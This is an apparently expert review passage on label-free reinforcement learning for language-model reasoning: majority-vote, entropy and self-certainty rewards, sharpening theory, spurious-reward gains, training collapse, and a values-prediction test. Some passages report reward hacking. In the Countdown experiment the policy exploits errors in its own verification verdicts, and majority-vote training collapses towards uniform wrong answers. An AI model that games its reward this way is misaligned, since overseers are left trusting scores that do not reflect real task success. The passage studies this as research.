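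He et al. checked the assumptions by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answers started with only 7% to 15% of the probability. All four kept their lead through 50 rounds and finished above 98%.

Ordinary training uses much smaller votes, often of eight samples, so the majority is less stable. On problem B, the right answer would beat its rival and win a vote of eight samples about 30% of the time, assuming the remaining answers all differ and ties are broken at random. With β = 1, one lucky vote would raise the right answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.54 and lower its rival's from 0.45 to 0.30. Real updates are far smaller, so one lucky vote rarely decides the outcome.

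### Can training beat the first vote?

If every problem behaved like A or B, we could predict the final accuracy before training. Accuracy on each problem would end at 100% if the first majority vote was right and at 0% if it was wrong. A single response's accuracy would therefore converge to that of a large majority vote by the untrained model. In the example, it would rise from 45% to 50%.

TTRL goes beyond this limit. Zuo et al. found that single responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with TTRL were more accurate than 64-sample votes by the untrained model on every benchmark they compared. He et al. extended the comparison to 1,024-sample votes. The untrained 1.5B model reached 37.3% by voting, while single responses from the trained model reached 48.9%. For the 7B model, the scores were 50.8% and 68.1%. (He et al. give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained scores are the ones Zuo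 et al. report for AMC.) Larger votes would not have closed the gap, since going from 32 samples to 1,024 lowered the 1.5B model's voting score by a point and raised the 7B model's by less than two.

At least one assumption must therefore be false, probably that of a stable majority. The model's votes became more accurate during training, so the winning answer must have changed from wrong to right on some problems.

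The formula can't produce this because it treats each problem's probabilities as separate. In a real model, the same parameters produce the answers to every problem, so an update on one problem also changes the probabilities for the others. He et al. even found that two problems the model hadn't trained on went from wrong to right while it trained on single problems for which the most rewarded response was mostly wrong.

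The improvement that carries over may be better reasoning or the habit of finishing within the token limit, which seems to explain part of TTRL's gain. A response that gets cut off can't count as a vote for the right answer, so learning to finish in time could improve the votes on many problems. He and colleagues conclude that TTRL "genuinely enhances" the model's ability, but the comparison can't separate better reasoning from better use of the token limit, and the untrained model's vote may have understated that model's ability.

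### Entropy and self-certainty rewards

He et al. fit most intrinsic rewards into one framework. Each reward compares the model's distribution p with an anchor distribution q, using the cross-entropy −Σ q(v) log p(v), which is large when p gives little probability to options that are likely under q. For trajectory-level entropy, q puts all its probability on the token the model sampled, and the reward is higher when p is closer to q. For self-certainty, q is uniform, and the reward is higher when p is further from q. Both rewards therefore favour a more concentrated p.

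Their argument that such rewards lead to sharpening is only a proof sketch. It assumes that a more probable response always gets a higher reward, which is true for the total log probability but not for several rewards in actual use:

- **Token-level entropy.** This reward is the same whichever token the model samples at the last step, likely or not.
- **Average log probability.** A response of 10 tokens at 80% each has a total probability of 11%, and one of 100 tokens at 95% each has 0.6%, but the second has the higher average and so the higher reward.
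- **Self-certainty.** An improbable response can also pass through distributions that are far from uniform. He and colleagues acknowledge that this reward needs a separate analysis.

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind EMPO, proves three narrower results about policy entropy, which is the average token-level entropy over the responses that the model samples.

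The result for token-level entropy is a true equivalence. The expected reward is exactly minus the policy entropy, so maximising one minimises the other.

For self-certainty, the proof shows only that entropy falls, and it assumes a "tabular softmax" policy, in which each option has its own score that can be adjusted without changing the others. Each score changes in proportion to the option's probability minus the average probability, so scores rise for options with above-average probability and fall for those below it. With four options at 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the average is 25%, so the scores change by +0.25, +0.05, −0.10 and −0.20 times the learning rate.

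For trajectory-level entropy, the proof also assumes natural policy gradient, an update rule that changes each score in proportion to its advantage. More probable responses have higher rewards, so they become even more probable and entropy falls.

These results say which way entropy moves, but not which answer benefits. The study also leaves out majority voting.

These proofs also differ from GRPO in how they use the reward. The self-certainty proof differentiates the reward with respect to the model's scores, whereas GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number and compares it with the others in the group. If the whole response is one token, every sample comes from the same distribution and gets the same entropy and self-certainty rewards, so all advantages are zero and GRPO changes nothing, even though the entropy could be lower. On longer responses, GRPO can lower entropy by favouring early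 tokens that lead to more confident steps later. These rewards therefore sharpen the model less directly than majority votes do, which may help explain why these rewards behave so differently in training.

### Raising probabilities to a power

The exact solution is especially simple when the reward is the log probability of the response under the original model. Multiplying a probability by e^(log probability / β) is the same as raising it to a power:

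new probability of y ∝ (old probability of y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, the exponent is 2, so the update squares every probability and rescales. Three responses at 50%, 30% and 20% become 66%, 24% and 11%. The ranking stays the same, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely response.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse this case as part of a general theory. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses it scores highly by its own measure of certainty. Such a process can't create information the model lacks, but it can make "hidden knowledge" easier to reach. A language model can quickly compute the probability of any given response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method solves every instance efficiently.

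A model can fail to produce the response to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose the first token is A with probability 55% or B with probability 45%. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, and after B there is only one. The most probable response starts with B and has a probability of 45%. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, starts with A and produces a response with a probability of 5.5%. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response if its probability is above 50%, so training only has to raise it above that level.

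Sharpening by sampling has a proven limit. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the average of 1 / (probability of the best response). If a model produces its best response once in 10,000 attempts, training needs on the order of 10,000 samples to find it. Some algorithms that deliberately explore can avoid this limit, but only for model classes with extra structure.

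The most probable response need not contain the most probable answer. Suppose the right answer has a total probability of 60%, spread evenly over 600 different derivations. One stock response with a wrong answer has 10%, and the remaining 30% is spread over 300 responses, each with a different wrong answer. Squaring each response's probability and renormalizing raises the stock response to 92% and cuts the right answer to about 6%. A majority vote would have chosen the right answer, because it counts all derivations of the same answer together.

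*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models directly towards the base model's probabilities raised to a chosen power, and describes majority voting as an extreme form of the same sharpening. Applying the power to whole responses made their length collapse, both with ordinary reinforcement learning and with the paper's own distribution-matching method. The target therefore causes the collapse, because summed log probabilities already favour short responses and an exponent above 1 strengthens that bias. Averaging over tokens instead of summing helped at first but later led to repetition. The final method corrects for length within the training objective, and it matched or exceeded GRPO trained with real answers.

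### Why the favoured answer tends to be right

The algebra explains why training amplifies the favoured answer, but not why that answer should be right. Huang and colleagues treat the link between confidence and accuracy as an empirical matter and offer some evidence. When Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered MATH problems, its correct responses had noticeably higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples also often beat greedy decoding across the seven models and six tasks they tried.

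Confidence and agreement are linked to accuracy partly because valid derivations of the same problem all reach the same answer, while mistaken ones can reach many different answers. Suppose a model is right with probability p and spreads its errors evenly over m wrong answers. The right answer is then the most common one whenever p is greater than 1 / (m + 1). This threshold is about 4.8% with 20 wrong answers, 25% for four-option multiple choice, and 50% for yes-or-no questions.

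The GPQA results fit this pattern. GPQA questions have four options. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started only slightly above chance, and its score fell under TTRL, while Qwen3-8B started at 48.1% and gained 4.9 points. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so errors can be spread over far more values.

However, wrong answers don't always differ from one another. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5 cents. If most of a model's samples contain the same tempting mistake, rewarding agreement will reinforce it.

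Another reason is that pretraining pushes models towards calibration, meaning that the answers they give a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. A model minimises its prediction loss by matching the frequencies in its training text, so if 80% of the relevant text gives a certain answer, the best prediction is to give that answer a probability of 80%. The resulting probabilities are calibrated to the truth only where the text is mostly right.

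Suppose a calibrated model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each is right with that frequency. If the model samples from these probabilities, it is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. If sharpening makes it always give the top answer, it is right 60% of the time, a gain of 14 percentage points. But the model is now less calibrated, because it gives a probability of nearly 100% to answers that are right 60% of the time. Further sharpening would not make it more accurate on these questions.

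Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask when growing confidence during a chain of reasoning means progress towards the right answer. They start by proving that it need not, since a model can become surer of a wrong answer. Their condition looks at all the reasoning steps that lower the entropy of the model's predicted answer. It holds if, averaged over those steps, the quantity

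log(probability of the right answer after the step / probability before it)

is positive. Individual steps may still mislead.

They argue that pretraining doesn't guarantee this condition. Pretraining can teach a model that reasoning predicts the answer that follows, but that answer may be wrong. Fine-tuning on correct worked solutions links the reasoning to right answers, and reinforcement learning with an answer key strengthens that link.

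Testing the condition at every step would take too much computation, so they measured a correlation along each response instead. The correlation is positive when the entropy of the predicted answer falls as the probability of the right answer rises. The table gives averages for four of the model pairs, on GSM8K and on the algebra problems in MATH.

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, instruct | MATH, base | MATH, instruct |
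|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |

A separate fine-tuning experiment confirmed that supervised training itself raises the correlation. The difference between the base models also fits the earlier finding that entropy training on a single problem greatly improved a Qwen base model but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B.

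The correlation doesn't reliably predict which models will improve, though. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has clearly positive correlations, yet the token-level entropy reward raised its maths average by only 0.3 points. This may be because the correlation tracks the predicted answer within a single response, while the reward compares token entropies across responses. Another possible reason is that a positive correlation indicates the direction in which sharpening will shift probability, but not how much is left to shift.

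Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the weak results on MATH to problems that are too hard for the models. That explanation doesn't fit the lowest value on MATH, −0.77, which came from a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Zuo and colleagues report that a similar 8B model with room for long responses scored 89.6% on MATH-500 before any label-free training. The correlation study put outputs without a readable answer into a "no answer" category, so a model that ran out of space could have appeared to grow confident in giving no answer.

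## Do these rewards teach anything new, and why does longer training undo the gains?

If training only moves probability towards answers the model already favoured, the trained model should not solve any problem it couldn't solve before. To test this, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training and compare pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 mostly reflects how reliable the model is, while pass@256 comes closer to showing which problems it can solve at all.

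### More reliable on fewer problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for models trained with known answers. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters against versions of the same models trained with GRPO. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

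After training, there were more problems that the models almost always solved, but also more that they never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

A base model with hundreds of attempts will guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one solution was valid at every step. Coding problems gave the same result as mathematics, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

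Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k measured. So the base model could have learned more than it did from reinforcement learning.

However, a high pass@k doesn't make an ability useful. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of 64%. Training that raises its success rate to 50% teaches it nothing new by this standard, but it makes a previously useless model useful to anyone who can't tell which attempts are correct.

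These experiments also used known answers. An intrinsic reward carries less information about which answer is right, so it would be surprising if it expanded the model's abilities where an answer key had not. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on errors in reward signals, provides more direct evidence. In one study of self-generated rewards, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

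Researchers still debate whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base version can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can if the training follows a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of problems.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the answer key with progressively worse rewards. The table shows how each reward affected the model's MATH-500 score, which started at 49.4%.

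| Reward | Responses that score 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | Those matching a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each response with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

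Majority voting beat random rewards by less than 6 points, so a large gain on this model is weak evidence that a reward contains useful information. On Llama and OLMo models, the random and incorrect rewards mostly left scores flat or lowered them. Yet of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

Shao and colleagues link the gains to "code reasoning", in which the model writes Python as part of its solution without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the spurious rewards, the share was around 90%. If only the share had changed, the score would have risen about 8 points, from 49.4% to 57.6%, so more than half of the gain from random rewards must have another source.

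It is also unclear why random rewards should favour any behaviour. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* points to GRPO's clip, which typically takes effect once a token's probability has changed by 20% of its starting value. A token that starts at 90% would have to reach 108% to trigger the clip, so the clip never limits its increases, but it does limit its decreases. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and tokens that were already likely become more likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also says that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, and argues that entropy is no substitute for a real reward.

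*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. Shao and colleagues found that rewards for anything other than the true answer changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models.

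*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so what a model has already learned affects the result.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat a well-prompted untrained one. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a commentary on the original paper, gives the disputed baseline as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. From that higher baseline, random rewards would have added 6.5 points and known answers 14.2. Random rewards would then provide less than half the benefit of known answers, compared with almost three-quarters in the original figures.

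### What improves early in training

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues examined what had changed when scores went up. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with intrinsic rewards, and counted its correct MATH-500 answers in the required format separately from those that weren't.

| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
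| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

In the first 20 steps, the model gained 28 right answers in the required format but had two fewer right answers regardless of format, so the whole gain came from following the format instructions. By step 40 the format was still good, but the model had 30 fewer right answers than at the start. (The paper gives the total of right answers at step 40 as 235, which is the number of wrong answers.) Zhang and colleagues add that shorter responses helped the model reach an answer before running out of space. Qwen2.5-Math, however, kept improving throughout the same training.

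To look for changes in reasoning, He and colleagues picked 25 MATH-500 problems at random and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 100 rounds, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They then checked whether the model's answer under greedy decoding had changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

Training changed whether the model's answer was right for only three problems, two of which went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22 runs, it made the model more confident without changing whether its answer was right. The two corrected problems fit the same pattern, because the response with the highest reward was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong.

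Some evidence also supports the other side, including the spread between problems mentioned earlier. Training separately on six problems whose most rewarded response was mostly wrong still corrected the model's answers to two problems outside the training data.

This shows that the effects of training spread between problems, and that rewarding a wrong answer to one problem need not damage the others. A general push towards confident responses is probably enough to explain the result, so it doesn't show that the model learned new mathematics from wrong answers. The two test problems were the same two that had gone from wrong to right in the single-problem runs, and on both, the model's confidence already favoured right answers.

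A larger experiment used 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. The vote was right on only one or two of them at the start of training, and on none after 100 steps. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose. The labels can't have taught the model anything about mathematics, so the gain must come from a change in how it answers, such as better formatting, finishing within the token limit, or committing to an answer it already favoured. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would show whether the confidence signal contributed anything.

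### Collapse

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. At first, the model did as well as or better than one trained on the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

They tried to prevent this for five intrinsic rewards by varying the sampling temperature, the KL penalty, the number of responses per problem and the mini-batch size (how many problems go into each update). Nearly every setting eventually failed. With a mini-batch of one, majority voting collapsed within 20 steps. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

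Taking the vote over more responses made training collapse sooner. Runs with 32 responses per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole first pass. More responses give a better estimate of the model's most common answer, but they also make the model converge on that answer faster, whether or not it is right.

Sharpening alone doesn't explain how far accuracy falls. If the model settled on its first majority answer to each problem, average accuracy would level off near the accuracy of those answers. But in several runs, the share of individual rewards that agreed with the true answers fell almost to zero. That happens only when nearly all the responses to nearly every problem agree on a wrong answer.

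The likely cause is that the same parameters produce the answers to all the problems. A model gets a perfect score for agreement if it gives the same answer to every question, which is easier than solving thousands of problems consistently. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a policy moving towards a single output. In another study, which Gupta and Joshi cite, accuracy on the training problems fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

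Whether training collapses depends heavily on the amount of data. He and colleagues trained on subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

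Their explanation is that a small set changes the model's behaviour only on those problems. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32, which supports this. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. With 32 problems, the model's responses to each problem soon all agreed, so they received identical rewards and the model had nothing left to learn from. With thousands of problems, some responses always still disagree, so training continues to change the model.

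This makes training on a small test set fairly safe. When the model trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its scores on both AMC and AIME 2024 rose and stayed up. Many early successes of label-free rewards also came from small test sets, so they provide little evidence about training on large ones.

The five rewards failed in three ways:

- **Gradual decline.** Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest and did not collapse within the first pass through the data.
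- **Very short answers.** Rewarding the probability of the whole response made the model's answers too brief, through the length bias described earlier.
- **Repetition.** Token-level and trajectory-level entropy, both averaged over the response, led the model to pad its answers with repeated text.

Self-certainty was stable, but its gains were small. It has also failed in longer runs elsewhere, and Gupta and Joshi list this among the field's open disagreements.

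Zhang and colleagues propose another reason for the decline. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" often mark where the model turns to a different line of reasoning. Many continuations are plausible at such points, so entropy is high and a confidence reward discourages these words. Over 80 steps of training with self-certainty, their frequency fell by 37% in Qwen3-1.7B and by more than half in Qwen2.5-3B. On this account, a model that hesitates too much first improves by hesitating less, then gets worse because it stops reconsidering its mistakes.

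The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation. In Qwen2.5-3B, the frequency of these words had already fallen by about 40% at step 20, when the model had lost only two of its 291 right answers. A better test would be to hold their frequency constant during training and see whether accuracy still fell.

### Which models benefit

Zhang and colleagues found that intrinsic rewards improved base models but did little for instruct models, and sometimes made them worse. To study the change between the two, they mixed the parameters of a base model with those of its instruct version. A mixture that was 15% instruct model still improved clearly during training, but one that was 20% barely improved.

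They attribute this to entropy, which was lower in the mixtures that failed to improve. But adding some of the instruct model also gives the mixture some of that model's ability to follow instructions. If the early gains are mostly better formatting, an instruct model has little left to gain, whatever its entropy. However, Prabhudesai and colleagues' entropy reward did improve an instruct model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and by more than a reward for format alone.

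Results from He and colleagues also count against entropy as the main explanation. They compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model fine-tuned on the solutions of a strong reasoning model. The base model started with higher entropy, but under majority voting its reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200, while the fine-tuned model's stayed above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version also collapsed, but later.

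Larger models did not collapse later. Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable for longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3B model based on Llama collapsed about 40 steps later than its 8B counterpart. Across seven models, a later collapse predicted a larger gain from training with known answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest collapsing a model on purpose to test whether it is worth training with known answers. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens of the full training runs and did not need known answers itself.

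In April 2026, Rahman and colleagues published the broadest comparison of models and subjects. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems, the last of which are rare in pretraining text. They tested intrinsic rewards on 1,024 problems that the model could solve sometimes but not always. Majority voting produced lasting improvement only in the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

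When trained on just eight maths problems with real answers, Llama reached a near-perfect training reward sooner than Qwen but improved less on other problems. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain the results. Llama instead lacked faithful reasoning, which Rahman and colleagues define as reasoning that is consistent with the answer and contains what is needed to justify it. They used another language model to judge faithfulness. Many of Llama's correct answers did not follow from the text before them, which suggests that it had memorised them.

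They then tried to fix the weakness before reinforcement learning began. They pretrained some copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Base on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned copies with and without this pretraining on 43,500 maths problems, using either full reasoning or only the final solutions. Under majority voting, only the copies fine-tuned on full reasoning improved substantially, and among these, the ones with extra pretraining improved most.

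This is good evidence that a model's earlier training determines whether it can learn from its own votes. The successful models had already learned the missing information from an answer key before the label-free stage began, because Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

### What an external check adds

An external check can correct a mistake that the model makes consistently and with confidence, but an intrinsic reward can't. If a model gives one wrong answer to a problem 45% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, a majority vote usually rewards the wrong answer. A program that tests each answer rewards the right one. Under the idealised update from the sharpening analysis with β = 1, the program's reward raises the right answer's probability from 30% to 54%, 76% and then 90% in three rounds. In GRPO, even a single correct answer among eight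 attempts gets an advantage of +2.6.

Such checks are useful because many solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. In Countdown, a puzzle that He and colleagues used, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 takes most people a while, but checking that 8 / (3 − 8/3) works is easy.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles. The model wrote a solution, then verified it in response to a second prompt, and its verdict served as the reward. Both models did much better than with trajectory-level entropy. Around step 200, the policy began to exploit errors in the verdicts. Reward accuracy dropped, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of puzzles solved kept rising.

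The verdict comes from the model itself, so this experiment shows that a model can be better at checking than at solving, although He et al. present it as an example of an external reward. Learning also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-trained version learned with both, and its score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

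A compiler or proof checker is independent in a stronger sense. Its result doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and samples that share an error all fail, however many there are. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence.

Training may need only a small amount of outside evidence. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, to confirm the majority answer before rewarding it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when trained with real answers. In another study, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse, provided the researchers chose those problems carefully instead of at random.

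The same signal can also become more useful once a check filters it. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, point out that ordinary entropy treats a variety of valid solutions and a variety of mistakes alike. They define an "effective entropy" that counts only responses whose answers pass a check:

effective entropy = −Σ r(y) × p(y) × log p(y), where r(y) is 1 if response y passes and 0 otherwise

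Their method raises this quantity, whereas the entropy rewards described earlier lower ordinary entropy. The method improved average accuracy compared with GRPO alone over six maths benchmarks for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but results for pass@32 were mixed.

Checks can also accept wrong answers. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. Unit tests can miss errors too. When researchers expanded the tests in the coding benchmark HumanEval 80-fold, pass@k fell by as much as 19 to 29%. If a model can find and repeat a wrong response that passes, training will reinforce it as if it were correct. Most questions of value don't have even an imperfect check like these.

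With an external check, training is no longer limited by the model's most likely answer, but the check can still reward only responses that the model samples. This is why Yue and colleagues could find narrowing in models trained on known answers. Further progress requires a way to generate new solutions, such as gradually harder problems, a better search, or partial results that later attempts can build on.

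Language models can do more than repeat known solutions. Systems that combine one with search and an external check have found mathematical results that no one had written down. FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), paired a model that wrote programs with an evaluator that ran and scored them. On the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain grid without any three lying in a line, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs.

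But a model could produce a new proof even if training only sharpened what it could already do. The base model might give the proof a tiny probability, and thousands of agents searching for a long time could find it, much as a model given many attempts (pass@k) can solve a problem that it fails in one attempt (pass@1). The proof also doesn't show which training rewards made it possible, or how the base model would have done with the same search and checker. To find out what intrinsic rewards can do alone, researchers would have to train copies of one base model with and without external checks, give them equal computation, and compare them on problems that neither has seen.

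## What happened when the same signals were tried on values, and why?

To test a confidence reward on individual values, researchers need a record of what many individual people value. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, 2024) built one from the World Values Survey, which covers the social, political, economic and religious views of people around the world. Agarwal and colleagues then tested their entropy rewards on this record and found that the rewards barely changed accuracy.

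### Predicting what one person values

The dataset, IndieValueCatalog, covers 93,279 people from more than 70 countries. Jiang and colleagues turned the answers to 253 survey questions into plain statements, such as "I feel very secure these days". A "refined" version has a separate statement for each possible answer, and a "polar" version merges answers that lean the same way.

A model reads up to 200 statements from one person and predicts which statement that person chose for each of 39 other questions. The survey recorded the real choice, so every question has a right answer.

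On the polar version, random guessing scores 45.4%. Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55.9% and 64.7%. GPT-4o scored 54.8% when it knew nothing about the person, 60.6% with 50 statements and 63.5% with 200. How much the statements helped depended on the topic:

| Topic | GPT-4o, no statements | GPT-4o, 200 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and well-being | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| Economic values | 58.3 | 58.0 |
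| Ethical values and norms | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Religious values | 37.2 | 72.8 |
| All 13 topics | 54.8 | 63.5 |

On happiness, GPT-4o predicted answers just as well without the statements describing the person, presumably because most people give similar answers. On religion, it predicted poorly without them. On economic values, the statements made no difference, either because people's economic views don't follow from their other answers or because GPT-4o hasn't learned how they are connected.

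None of the ten models beat a simple rule that ignores the person and picks the most common survey answer to each question. That rule scored 65.0%.

Training on labels helped a lot. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on up to 1,600 labelled examples per question, which raised its score from 54.3% to 74.7% on the polar version and from 38.0% to 60.6% on the refined one. (A chart in the same paper shows 58.2% for the untrained model on the polar version, so the gain may be a few points smaller.) About half of the polar gain could come from learning the most common answer to each question, since always giving that answer scores 65.0%. The other half requires knowing how one person's answers relate to each other. A statistical method with no language model, which copies the most common answer among the most similar people in the whole survey, reached 73.7%.

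### The entropy test

Agarwal and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 52 statements from each person, four per topic, and asked it to choose between statements on other questions. They trained it without the answers on 70,200 prompts about 900 people, then tested it on roughly 5,400 prompts about 200 other people.

The model scored 65.9% before training, 66.0% after either entropy fine-tuning or training with the token-level reward, and 66.3% after training with the trajectory-level reward. The largest gain is about 22 more correct answers out of 5,400, which could easily be chance.

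Agarwal and colleagues had expected this. They suggest that pretraining gives a model coarse ideas about what people value, and that its confidence reflects those ideas rather than the person in the prompt.

This is thin evidence for a general claim about values. It covers one model, one dataset and one family of rewards, and it leaves out majority voting and self-certainty. The results table also has no run with labels, so we can't see how much this model could have gained. The Llama result suggests there was room to improve, but Llama saw more statements per person.

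The test also differs from the successful maths runs in more than its subject:

- **The starting model.** The maths runs started from a base model and this one from an instruct model, and intrinsic rewards often do little for instruct models. This can't be the whole explanation, because Prabhudesai and colleagues' entropy reward improved the same instruct model on reasoning tests.
- **The form of the answer.** Picking a statement from a short list leaves little to gain from better formatting or from finishing in time.
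- **The way of choosing.** Jiang and colleagues always took the model's most likely answer. If Agarwal and colleagues did the same, and the model answered without much reasoning first, then making it surer of its favourite statement couldn't change its score at all.

### Chat, advice and creative writing

Most other label-free experiments outside mathematics and coding measure how good a response is in general, usually with a language model as the judge. The scores therefore reflect how that judge applies shared standards such as clarity and helpfulness, and they can't show whether a response suits a particular person.

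Self-certainty training on maths problems raised Qwen2.5-3B's AlpacaEval score from 3.7% to 7.1% and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 2.1% to 4.3%. Zhao and colleagues also ran GRPO with the real maths answers, and it did almost as well, at 6.9% and 4.0%. Maths answers contain no information about what people want from a chat assistant, so most of the gain probably comes from something that any successful training run would teach, rather than from rewarding confidence. The smaller model's gain fairly clearly came from writing less repetitive nonsense. It often replied to chat prompts with such text before training, and both kinds of training reduced the problem.

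Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, offer a cleaner comparison by using the same reward to train the same model, Qwen3-4B, on both kinds of task. The reward, EMPO, favours responses that fall in large clusters of similar meaning. After training on competition maths, the model's average over four maths tests rose from 64.5% to 71.5%, almost matching the 71.7% achieved by training with real answers. After training on open-ended requests, its score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, fell from 29.9 to 29.2. Within WildBench, its score rose from 16.4 to 17.6 on maths, stayed at 51.0 on creative writing, and fell from 48.7 to 45.7 on information and advice.

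Two other runs in the same experiment complicate the contrast between reasoning and values. DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, raised the WildBench score only to 30.3, so preference labels barely helped either. SARL, another label-free reward, raised it to 39.0.

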